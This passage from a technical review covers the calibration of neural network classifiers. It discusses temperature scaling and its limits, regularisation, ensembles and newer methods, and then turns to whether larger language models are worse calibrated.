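Larger networks keep all of their advantage in accuracy, because temperature scaling leaves every answer unchanged. Their probabilities often gain more from it than those of smaller networks. The figures that Guo and colleagues report for CIFAR-100 show this for the two networks with which their paper opens:

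| | LeNet (5 layers) | ResNet (110 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test error, before and after | 44.9% | 27.8% |
| ECE before | 4.85% | 16.53% |
| ECE after | 2.02% | 1.26% |
| Log loss before | 1.664 | 1.498 |
| Log loss after | 1.656 | 1.044 |

Temperature scaling removed 30% of the ResNet's log loss and less than 1% of LeNet's. Before the correction, the ResNet was 17 points more accurate than LeNet, but its calibration error was 12 points higher. Afterwards, choosing the ResNet for its accuracy no longer meant accepting much worse calibration. The remaining difference in ECE could come from chance and the choice of bins, so it does not show that the ResNet was now better calibrated than LeNet.

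The two designs differ in much more than depth, but comparisons within families of networks lead to a similar conclusion. Minderer and colleagues found that larger members of most families still had slightly higher ECEs after temperature scaling, along with lower classification errors. Part of the effect of size on calibration therefore remains after temperature scaling, but it is far smaller than the 2017 gap.

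The choice of calibration method matters because histogram binning would have reduced the ImageNet ResNet's accuracy by more than any reasonable increase in depth could add.

### When recalibration changes which model is best

Developers usually choose a model first and correct it afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this order can lead them to the wrong model. In a post-hoc reversal, model A does better than model B before the correction and worse after it. The paper studies temperature scaling together with two kinds of averaging, one over the weights that a network had at the end of each epoch and the other over the scaled logits of networks from separate training runs.

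Temperature scaling cannot change which of two networks has the lower test error, but it can change which has the lower log loss if the more accurate network is also much more overconfident.

Ranjan and colleagues found such reversals mainly on data with many wrong labels. They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 images labeled by human annotators, and in the noisiest version about 40% of the labels were wrong. During training, the networks' test loss rose while their test error was still falling. Temperature scaling made the two curves move together again, so the same epoch could be good by both measures. The best temperature also increased with the number of epochs, as expected if training keeps enlarging the logits.

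In the noisiest version, the log loss over training time showed double descent before temperature scaling but not after it. In some other cases, double descent appeared only after scaling. This can happen because the steady growth of the logits hides a second descent in the quality of the underlying predictions, and scaling removes that growth.

The ranking of network widths also reversed. With the noisiest labels and no early stopping, the best single networks had about 10 filters in their first group of layers. After both kinds of averaging, the best width was about 50 filters for test error and about 25 for temperature-scaled log loss. Averaging caused the change in test error, since temperature scaling cannot affect it. A developer who compared only single networks would have rejected the widths that gave the best final system.

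The remedy is to compare models after the correction. On satellite photographs from 62 land-use classes, choosing the final epoch this way lowered the test error of the averaged networks from 38.0% to 34.9%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR with clean labels.

Berta and colleagues reached a similar recommendation from theory. They estimate refinement error as the log loss that remains after temperature scaling, stop training when this estimate is lowest, and correct the calibration error afterwards. Ordinary early stopping uses the sum of the two errors, so it can end training while refinement error is still falling.

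### Errors that differ between classes and inputs

Suppose a network labels half of its test images "cat" and half "truck", always with confidence 0.90. The cat predictions are right 75% of the time and the truck predictions 97%, so overall accuracy is 86%. Temperature scaling lowers every confidence to 0.86, and ECE falls from 4% to zero. But the network is still overconfident by 11 points in its cat predictions and underconfident by 11 points in its truck predictions. Vector scaling could treat the two classes differently. Kumar and colleagues mention experiments in which vector scaling did better than temperature scaling on class-by-class calibration but worse on calibration of the top prediction.

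Errors can also differ between inputs with the same predicted class, and some methods respond by giving each input its own temperature:

- *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets T = a(1 − q) + b, where q is the input's rank by confidence, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With a = 1 and b = 1, an input at the 90th percentile gets a temperature of 1.1 and one at the 10th percentile gets 1.9.
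- Guo, Tao and colleagues set the temperature from the gap between an input's highest logits.

*Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes an earlier extension of temperature scaling that still uses the same temperatures for every input. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities at a fitted temperature, the probabilities from the unscaled logits, and a uniform distribution over the classes.

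These methods still keep the predicted class because they never change the order of the classes for a given input. Mattei and Loureiro prove that among corrections that transform the logits linearly, as matrix scaling does, temperature scaling is the only one that can never change a prediction. A more flexible method must therefore give up either linearity, as these do, or the guarantee of unchanged accuracy. They consider it still an open question why temperature scaling, the simplest option, works so well.

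None of these methods can assign different confidence to a blurred photograph and a sharp one with the same logits, even if the network misclassifies blurred photographs twice as often.

### The ranking of cases

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order of a network's confidences. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that it applies a strictly increasing function to the probability, so refinement stays the same and any gain in log loss comes from better calibration. A hospital that sends the least certain cases to a doctor depends on the order of the confidences more than on their values. If the network is more confident about an ambiguous scan than a clear one, it will still be more confident about the ambiguous scan after temperature scaling.

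With more than two classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose a network gives one image probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes and almost nothing for the rest. It gives a second image 0.60 for one class and 0.05 for each of eight others, so the second image has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, the first image's confidence is about 0.52, but the second's falls to 0.30 because its eight small probabilities each rise to about 0.09.

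Such a change may help or harm the ranking of the inputs. T is chosen to correct the general level of confidence, so any effect on the ranking is a by-product. Scaling neither adds nor removes information, since multiplying the scaled logits by T recovers the original ones.

### Classes that overlap

In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) find that even the best possible temperature fails to restore calibration when some inputs could belong to either of two classes and the network has fitted its training set exactly.

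Suppose a network classifies images into 100 classes, and one kind of image belongs to class A half the time and to class B the other half. Near a training image labeled A, the network gives A a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. Because B has the same logit as the 98 irrelevant classes, it gets the same probability as they do at every temperature. A temperature of about 2.2 gives A the correct probability of 0.5 but gives B 0.005 instead of 0.5.

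They prove that for networks of this kind, the error in the full set of probabilities grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, as it would for a network that gave every class the same probability, even if someone chooses T knowing the true probabilities. The proof assumes that the network gives all the wrong classes similar logits at each training example, and that its logits change little nearby. A network that gave B the second-highest logit would do better. The theorem also concerns all the class probabilities together. In the example with A and B, the top prediction is perfectly calibrated, so ECE would be zero.

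Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are weaker evidence for this limit than their theorem. In one, they trained networks to separate two classes that overlapped almost completely, and reported a log loss of 4.30 and an ECE of 47% after temperature scaling. A very high temperature would have given both classes a probability of about 0.5, with a log loss of 0.69 and an ECE close to zero. On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, they reported a log loss of 5.95, although equal probabilities for all ten classes would have given 2.30. The search for T must have stopped far from the best value. They followed the 2017 implementation, so the fault that Berta and colleagues later found in that code may be the reason.

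### Calibration that nobody can verify

After temperature scaling, a network can still give almost any confidence between 0 and 1 and rarely gives exactly the same one twice, so researchers can't check its accuracy at each value separately. They instead group predictions with similar confidence into bins, where overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out and hide errors. When Kumar and colleagues used finer bins, the measured calibration error of their recalibrated ImageNet network at least doubled. They conclude that networks corrected by continuous rescaling methods such as temperature scaling are less well calibrated than earlier work had reported.

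Histogram binning avoids the problem because it outputs only a few distinct values, and each can be checked. But to reach a calibration error of ε with B distinct values, it needs a number of examples proportional to B/ε², while a rescaling method needs a number proportional to 1/ε² if its family of functions contains a good enough correction. With 100 values and a target error of 1%, that is a million examples for binning and 10,000 for rescaling, ignoring constant factors.

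Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods:

1. Fit a smooth correction, such as Platt scaling, on one part of the calibration set.
2. Use a second part to choose bins that each hold the same number of corrected confidences.
3. Use a third part to find the average corrected confidence in each bin, and give that average for every future prediction in the bin.

Histogram binning would instead give the share of correct predictions in the bin. With 25 predictions that are right 80% of the time, that share has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The corrected confidences in a narrow bin might all lie between 0.79 and 0.81, so their average has almost no chance error. The combined method needs roughly 1/ε² + B examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

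With 100 bins, the scaling-binning calibrator had a calibration error 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and about one fifth as large on ImageNet. If its smooth correction has the wrong shape, the bin averages keep part of the resulting error. Replacing many confidences with one also discards some information about which predictions are more likely to be correct, although Kumar and colleagues prove that this loss is small with many bins.

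### Distribution shift

Temperature scaling assumes that the calibration set resembles the data on which the network is later used. Suppose the two-class network with margins of 10 has a temperature of 4.55, which gives it a confidence of 0.90 and matches its accuracy on clear photographs. A new camera then produces blurred photographs, on which the margins stay the same size but accuracy drops to 70%. The confidence is still 0.90, so ECE is 20%. The right temperature is now 10/ln(7/3), or about 11.8, but the network's outputs are the same as before, so they can't be used to detect the error.

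Hekler and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration on damaged ImageNet photographs. For newer image classifiers, it clearly helped on ordinary images and at the two mildest levels of damage. The benefit shrank as the damage grew, and under severe damage calibration was sometimes worse than with no correction, most clearly for EVA. The performance gap between temperature scaling and more elaborate methods, such as isotonic regression, also narrowed as the damage grew. The Swin Transformer hardly responded to any of the corrections on shifted data.

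Underconfidence on ordinary images probably explains how temperature scaling can worsen calibration on damaged ones. EVA is underconfident on ordinary images, so its fitted temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence. Suppose a network's average confidence is 9 points below its accuracy on ordinary images but only 3 points below on damaged ones. A correction that adds 9 points in both cases closes the gap on ordinary images but leaves the network overconfident by 6 points on damaged ones.

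The newer networks still had lower ECEs than the older ones after correction, even under severe shifts. But finding the right temperature for any of these networks under new conditions requires labelled examples from those conditions, which a developer often doesn't have until the network is in use.

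## Can changes to training or ensembles of networks prevent the miscalibration?

Limiting overconfidence during training and averaging the probabilities of several networks can both lower ECE. However, some training methods lose their advantage once the networks they are compared with are temperature-scaled. Averaging lowers confidence, so it improves calibration only when the individual networks are overconfident.

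### Limiting confidence during training

Weight decay keeps the logits from growing without limit after a network fits every training example. It adds almost no computation, but finding a good strength means training the network several times. Guo and colleagues found that the strength with the best accuracy can be too weak for good calibration.

Label smoothing changes the training targets. With K classes and a strength ε, the target for class k is

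$$\tilde y_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where y<sub>k</sub> is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the true class has a target of 0.955 and each other class has 0.005. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by ln(0.955/0.005), or 5.25. A larger gap raises the loss, so the logits stop growing.

Focal loss keeps the original labels but gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. If p<sub>y</sub> is the probability of the true class, the loss is

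$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

With γ = 3, an example whose correct class has probability p<sub>y</sub> = 0.9 adds 0.0001 to the focal loss, compared with 0.105 under cross-entropy. At p<sub>y</sub> = 0.5, it adds 0.087 instead of 0.69. Focal loss still falls as p<sub>y</sub> approaches 1, so it slows the growth of the logits but doesn't stop it. It can also cause underconfidence. If one of two classes is correct for 90% of a group of identical inputs, focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of about 0.65.

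Mixup blends pairs of training examples. For a random number a between 0 and 1, it replaces examples (x, y) and (x′, y′) with

$$\tilde x = a\,x+(1-a)\,x', \qquad \tilde y = a\,y+(1-a)\,y'$$

In mixup, a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the best gap between the two logits is only 0.85. Blending takes very little computation. Mixup is also a strong form of data augmentation, which Carrell and colleagues expect to help calibration by narrowing the generalisation gap. But Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained with mixup were typically underconfident. The test images, unlike those used in training, are not blends.

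Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Slumbering to Precision*, compared label smoothing and focal loss with temperature scaling in a 152-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 6.2% | 0.602 |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 84.9% | 1.7% | 0.563 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 85.2% | 2.7% | 0.617 |
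| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 85.0% | 1.0% | 0.543 |

Focal loss did better than temperature scaling on both ECE and log loss. Label smoothing more than halved ECE but made log loss slightly worse, so its lower ECE did not mean better probabilities overall.

### Regularised networks after temperature scaling

To find which training method gives the best final result, *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021) applied temperature scaling to all the networks it compared, rather than to only one. The table shows the results for 32-layer ResNets.

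| Dataset and training | Accuracy | ECE before | Fitted temperature | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.5% | 6.4% | 2.51 | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 90.1% | 2.7% | 0.96 | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 87.8% | 3.0% | 0.76 | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 64.6% | 19.5% | 2.19 | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-100, label smoothing | 63.7% | 2.3% | 1.04 | 1.37% |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 60.4% | 2.3% | 0.97 | 2.14% |

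On CIFAR-10, ordinary training had the highest ECE before temperature scaling and the lowest afterwards. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing matched its ECE after scaling. Further experiments used datasets of house numbers and news articles, and tested a penalty on large logits. After scaling, the logit penalty was the only method that beat ordinary training, and it did so in only one comparison, on news articles.

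These results may be somewhat unfair to the regularised networks, because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its test ECE before temperature scaling. A different strength might have given a better result after scaling.

They attribute this to regularisation removing useful differences between examples. They called a training image easy if the network classified it correctly early in training and never got it wrong again. After ordinary training, the largest logits covered a wide range, and easy and hard images could still be partly told apart. Label smoothing squeezed the logits into a narrow range in which easy and hard images overlapped. This fits the formula, which sets the same ideal logit gap for every training image.

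The regularised networks' average confidence was close to their accuracy, so their fitted temperatures were close to 1. But they were still overconfident in their less confident predictions, and a single temperature cannot correct overconfidence in some predictions and underconfidence in others. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates made it harder to detect misclassified examples.

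Wang and colleagues also tried a loss that gives extra weight to confident examples, the opposite of focal loss. It made networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets. High confidence during training is therefore not harmful if temperature scaling corrects it later.

### ECE and log loss can disagree

*Calibration Bottleneck* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) extended the objection to weight decay. As weight decay increased in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the ECE before temperature scaling fell at first, but the ECE after scaling kept rising. The paper also compared several training methods on four datasets with two network designs. The table gives the results for one design on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling.

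| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73.8% | 2.61% | 0.99 |
| Weight decay | 77.3% | 4.60% | 0.92 |
| Label smoothing | 76.2% | 4.41% | 1.05 |
| Focal loss | 74.2% | 1.19% | 0.92 |
| Mixup | 76.9% | 1.18% | 0.92 |

Weight decay gave the highest ECE but a lower log loss than standard training. It improved refinement more than it worsened calibration, so its probabilities were better overall. The same was true on CIFAR-10, but on house numbers and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) weight decay raised log loss.

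Label smoothing improved accuracy but worsened the log loss after temperature scaling in all eight combinations of dataset and design. Focal loss improved this loss in five of the eight, and mixup improved it on both CIFAR datasets but not on the other two. A developer therefore cannot assume that regularisation helps or harms the final probabilities without checking the method and dataset.

Chidambaram and Ge note that modified training methods often outperform temperature scaling, and they prove that temperature scaling can fail badly when classes overlap.

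### The role of the last layers

To find where networks become harder to recalibrate, Wang and Zhang trained linear classifiers on the outputs of successive layers in VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-110. After temperature scaling, their ECE fell from the early layers to the middle ones and then rose sharply in the last few. In ResNet-18, going from layer 15 to layer 17 raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points on average but clearly increased ECE. Stronger weight decay made the increase in ECE larger.

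Wang and Zhang suspect that the last layers discard too much information about the image. Decoders reconstructed the image less accurately from the outputs of the last layers, especially with strong weight decay. This is only a correlation, but an experiment with progressively layer-peeled training supports their explanation. In this method, the whole network trains at first, and then the developer freezes its layers in stages from the last to the first, which gives the last layers less time to compress their inputs. On CIFAR-100, with the design in the table above, the method reached 75.5% accuracy, an ECE of 0.93% and a log loss of 0.86 after temperature scaling. It gave a lower log loss than standard training in all eight combinations of dataset and design.

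The rise in ECE is across layers within one network, so it does not show that deeper networks are harder to recalibrate. Harmful layers made up a larger share of VGG-11, the shallowest of the four networks, than of ResNet-18 or ResNet-50.

### Stopping when refinement is best

Early stopping limits the logits, but it may end training while the network is still learning to separate the classes.

For their linear classifier, Berta and colleagues give an exact condition for calibration when the two classes are equally common and have the same spread. Let s be the standard deviation of the logits within each class, and let a be the distance between the two classes' average logits, measured in those standard deviations. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier is perfectly calibrated when

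$$s = a$$

At an error rate of 10%, a = 2.56, so the standard deviation of the logits, s, should also be 2.56. At an error rate of 5%, s should be 3.29. Better weights increase a, and a larger weight norm increases s. If the network separates its training examples completely, s can exceed its ideal value while a is still increasing and improving refinement.

Suppose a network has these errors on its validation set during training:

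| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Ordinary early stopping selects epoch 50, where log loss is lowest. If temperature scaling then removes all the calibration error, the final log loss is 0.30. Epoch 150 has a higher log loss before temperature scaling, but its log loss afterwards is 0.25.

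Berta and colleagues' alternative selects the epoch with the lowest log loss after temperature scaling. They tested it on a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each trained ten times for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. It gave a lower test log loss than ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling, and did so more consistently than stopping at the best validation accuracy. On tabular data, it helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were less clear on small or easy datasets.

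Fitting a temperature after every epoch takes little extra computation. Developers can use the same measure, the quality of a network's probabilities after correction, to choose the strength of weight decay or label smoothing. Comparing networks this way answers much of Wang and colleagues' objection.

### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually with the same design, that start from different random weights. For M networks, the ensemble's prediction is

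$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

Training, storing and running the ensemble costs about M times as much as using one network.

A network's output depends partly on its random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks reduces this dependence. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, found that outputs varied most between networks near the interpolation threshold. When they averaged the outputs of 20 networks in a test on handwritten digits, the test error barely changed as the networks were widened beyond the threshold. They conclude that width normally lowers error beyond the threshold mainly by making a network's output less dependent on its starting weights.

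Their theory also suggests how to divide a fixed computing budget. Beyond the threshold, the extra error caused by random starting weights is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\sqrt{N}}$$

for n averaged networks with N parameters each. One network with four times as many parameters has half as much extra error. Four networks of the original size have a quarter as much, with the same total number of parameters. Several smaller networks are therefore better than one large network, as long as each stays beyond the threshold. At the threshold itself, the outputs vary too much for a modest number of networks to average out the differences.

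Geiger and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using networks with three convolutional layers and between 2 and 2,048 filters per layer. The threshold was at about 28 filters. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters had 67% to 72% accuracy, and the best single networks, with 1,280 filters, had about 77.5%. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks with 64 filters each gave 80.7% accuracy. Together, those 20 networks need about a twentieth of the computation of one network with 1,280 filters, because computation grows roughly with the square of the number of filters.

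This experiment measured accuracy but not calibration. The evidence on calibration is mixed. Averaging helped greatly near the threshold in Cheng and Spiegel's random-label experiment but raised ECE in narrow Wide ResNets.

### Why an ensemble needs its own temperature

Averaging well-calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose two networks use different clues to choose between two equally common classes. Each has a confidence of 0.8 on every input and is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of inputs and are right on 94% of those, but their average confidence there is still 0.8. When they disagree, the average gives both classes the correct probability of 0.5.

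Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version of this for two classes. For a model that gives class 1 the probability p, they define

$$D(p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr]$$

where Y is 1 for class 1 and 0 for the other. This score is zero for a calibrated model and tends to be negative for an underconfident one. For the average of M models,

$$D(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}D(p_m)-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,l}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_m-p_l)^2\bigr]$$

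The last term grows as the models disagree more. In the example, both networks have a score of zero, but their average has a score of −0.058. Averaging overconfident networks can bring a positive score closer to zero, which explains why ensembles often seem to improve calibration.

Combining mixup with averaging can worsen calibration, since both lower confidence. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on the full CIFAR-100 dataset and averaged predictions made with different randomly chosen units switched off. Expected calibration error rose from 4.9% for the single models to 9.1% for the average.

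Some researchers recommend averaging the networks' probabilities and then fitting one temperature to the result. In tests with small training sets, such as 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, this could halve the ECE of an ordinary ensemble. Calibrating each network before averaging does not fix the ensemble's miscalibration. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) examined conflicting earlier results on this question.

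Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared tuning ensemble members separately and jointly on image, graph, tabular and text data. Joint tuning generally gave equal or better results, though the size of the benefit varied. The gains were clearest for temperature scaling and early stopping. A shared temperature worked about equally well whether applied before or after averaging the members' predictions, but only scaling after averaging guarantees that the ensemble's predicted classes stay the same.

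Joint temperature scaling adds almost no computation. Joint tuning of weight decay takes a lot, because testing each strength requires training the whole ensemble, and its benefits were less clear. All the networks also need to share some held-out examples, which leaves fewer for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which the networks' held-out sets only partly overlap.

Studies outside standard image classification disagree about whether temperature scaling improves the calibration of ensembles. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), ensembles that predicted El Niño conditions were underconfident, and temperature scaling after averaging brought their ECE back to the range of the single networks. But *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that the same procedure gave inconsistent improvements over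 averaging alone. On a dataset of crack paths in materials, temperature scaling before averaging made the results much worse.

### Training the network and its calibration together

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) proposes a method, COG, that needs no separate calibration set. In its simplest version, the last layer acts as the calibrator and learns more slowly than the rest of the network. Both parts minimise log loss on the same training batches, so the only extra work is searching for a second learning rate.

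Larger logits still lower this loss once the network fits its training set, so COG does not remove the cause of overconfidence. The slower last layer may keep the logits from growing as much during a training run of fixed length. The table shows results for 101-layer ResNets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
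| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| COG | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

On CIFAR-10, COG matched temperature scaling in log loss but was slightly less accurate. Matrix scaling did better than both, with a log loss of 0.28. On house numbers, COG had a log loss of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for temperature scaling.

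COG's large advantage over the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 comes partly from its higher accuracy, and the ordinary network was a weak baseline. In 2017, the 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues reached 72.2% accuracy and, after temperature scaling, a log loss of 1.044, both slightly better than COG's. COG may therefore have made up for a poor training procedure more than it improved on a good one.

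COG's results on damaged images were also mixed. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 68.8%, versus 74.3% for the ordinary network, and its log loss was 1.57, versus 1.19 for temperature scaling. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, its log loss was lower than temperature scaling's but higher than label smoothing's.

### Sleep-like replay

Delanois and colleagues adjust a finished network's weights with a procedure inspired by the way brains replay memories during sleep. They apply it only to the fully connected layers at the end of the network:

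1. Replace each unit's usual output with a simple on-or-off signal, and rescale the weights to keep the units active.
2. Feed in random signals whose average strengths match those of the features in the training data.
3. Strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active, and weaken it when only the receiving unit is.
4. Restore the original scale and type of output.

These updates use no labels, but replay still needs them because the team searched for the best settings on labelled validation data. This search also makes replay take more computation than fitting a temperature. Unlike temperature scaling, replay can raise confidence on some images while lowering it on others.

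On the 152-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, replay reduced ECE by 79%, to about 1.3%, while temperature scaling reduced it by 73%. Temperature scaling gave the lower log loss, at 0.563 compared with 0.570. On ImageNet, replay's effect depended on the network's final layers:

| Network | Original ECE | After replay | After temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
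| ResNet-152 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-152 with extra final layers | 7.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| VGG19 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.2% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

Replay barely improved calibration in the ordinary ResNets, which have a single fully connected layer. Adding layers made it effective, but those layers had themselves raised ECE. After replay, the enlarged ResNet-152 had the same ECE as the ordinary one with temperature scaling, but lower accuracy (75.9% versus 77.7%). In GoogLeNet, replay lowered ECE but also reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 60.1%.

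### Tests at different depths and widths

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of network size. Wang et al. compared label smoothing, focal loss and the logit penalty on CIFAR and got similar results with 32-layer and 110-layer ResNets. Replay did not improve ordinary ResNets with either 50 or 152 layers. Berta et al. and Kalampalikis et al. each tested a ResNet and a Wide ResNet, which differ in both depth and width. Geiger et al. covered by far the widest range of widths but did not measure calibration.

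A fair comparison across sizes would have to retune each method for every network. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on more CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy rose, and the best ECE came at lower strengths of label smoothing and focal loss. If greater width or depth also improves accuracy, a strength chosen for a small network could make a large one underconfident. ECE would then rise with size because the strength was fixed, even if both networks could be equally well calibrated.

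## Do larger language models become worse calibrated?

As pretrained language models grow, their calibration error usually stays about the same or falls, whereas Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated. Chat models are often overconfident, but this depends more on how developers train them after pretraining and how hard the questions are than on their size.

### Four kinds of confidence

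A language model is a classifier that runs over and over. Given some text, it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers can get a confidence from it in four main ways:

- the probability of the most likely next token
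- the probability of an answer option, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question
- agreement among sampled answers, which is the share of repeated attempts that give the most common answer
- stated confidence, which the model writes as part of its answer ("I am 90% sure")

Results for one kind of confidence need not hold for another. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris" half the time and with "The capital" or "It's" the other half, yet name Paris in 49 of 50 attempts. The probability of its most likely first token is then about 0.5, but the agreement among its answers is 0.98. Stated confidence is generated text, so it need not match any of the model's probabilities.

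### Why pretraining may prevent overconfidence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It often trains on each text only once or a few times, so its loss on training text can stay close to its loss on new text. If overconfidence comes from a gap between these losses, as it seems to in image classifiers, making a language model larger should do little to make it overconfident.

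The ScaleCNN and Pythia models had very different amounts of training data for their size. The widest ScaleCNN had 4.7 million parameters and was trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, so it had about 94 parameters per image. The largest model in Pythia, a family of open language models, has 12 billion parameters, with 25 training tokens for each parameter. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026).

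Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point to a difference in training habits. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often keep training as the test loss climbs. The two explanations are compatible, since a small generalisation gap also keeps the test loss from rising.

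Both explanations predict that pretrained language models of any size will be well calibrated. Most of the evidence supports this prediction, but it does not show which explanation is right. Finding out would require training models of several sizes on repeated text, well past the point of lowest test loss.

### Size in pretrained models

The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. They measured ECE from the probabilities the models assigned to the lettered options, using ten equal-mass bins. In almost all cases, calibration improved with model size. It also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

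Good calibration depended on the question format. When the team replaced one option with "none of the above", even the largest model became less accurate and less well calibrated, because it chose that option too rarely. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so higher accuracy alone did not explain why larger models were better calibrated.

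*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. This is weak evidence about size, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and the two models may differ in many other ways.

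The most direct test measures the calibration of next-token probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made about 90,000 predictions with each model on web text from August 2026, which reduces the chance that the models had already seen it. ECE was between 0.4% and 1.6% for ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and between 0.6% and 1.3% for seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. ECE fell by 0.76 percentage points from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, and nearly all of that drop occurred below 14 billion parameters.

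Those numbers are close to the smallest the test could detect. With 15 bins and 90,000 independent predictions, chance can raise ECE by up to about half a point. So the larger models may be better calibrated than they appear, and small differences between them mean little.

Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by less than 0.05% in each of 45 pretrained language models, compared with 30% for the 110-layer ResNet of 2017. More flexible corrections, which could also change the probabilities of less likely tokens, lowered it by at most 0.34% and tended to help less as models grew. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a small gain does not prove good calibration, because a better correction might fix errors that theirs missed.

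A result from the Pythia family fits the generalisation-gap hypothesis. Correcting the top token's probability reduced log loss by 0.018% at 2.8 billion parameters and by 0.044% at 12 billion. All Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest had the least data per parameter. But these reductions are tiny, and we cannot tell from them whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

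Calibration is harder to maintain when a model continues its own text. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, their average entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, equals its average log loss on real text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy at each step of generated text with the log loss on human text. The gap shrank very slowly with model size, with an exponent of about −0.10, so a tenfold increase in size would remove only about a fifth of it. Models of different sizes had similar errors on ordinary text, while larger models had somewhat smaller errors on code.

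### From tokens to whole answers

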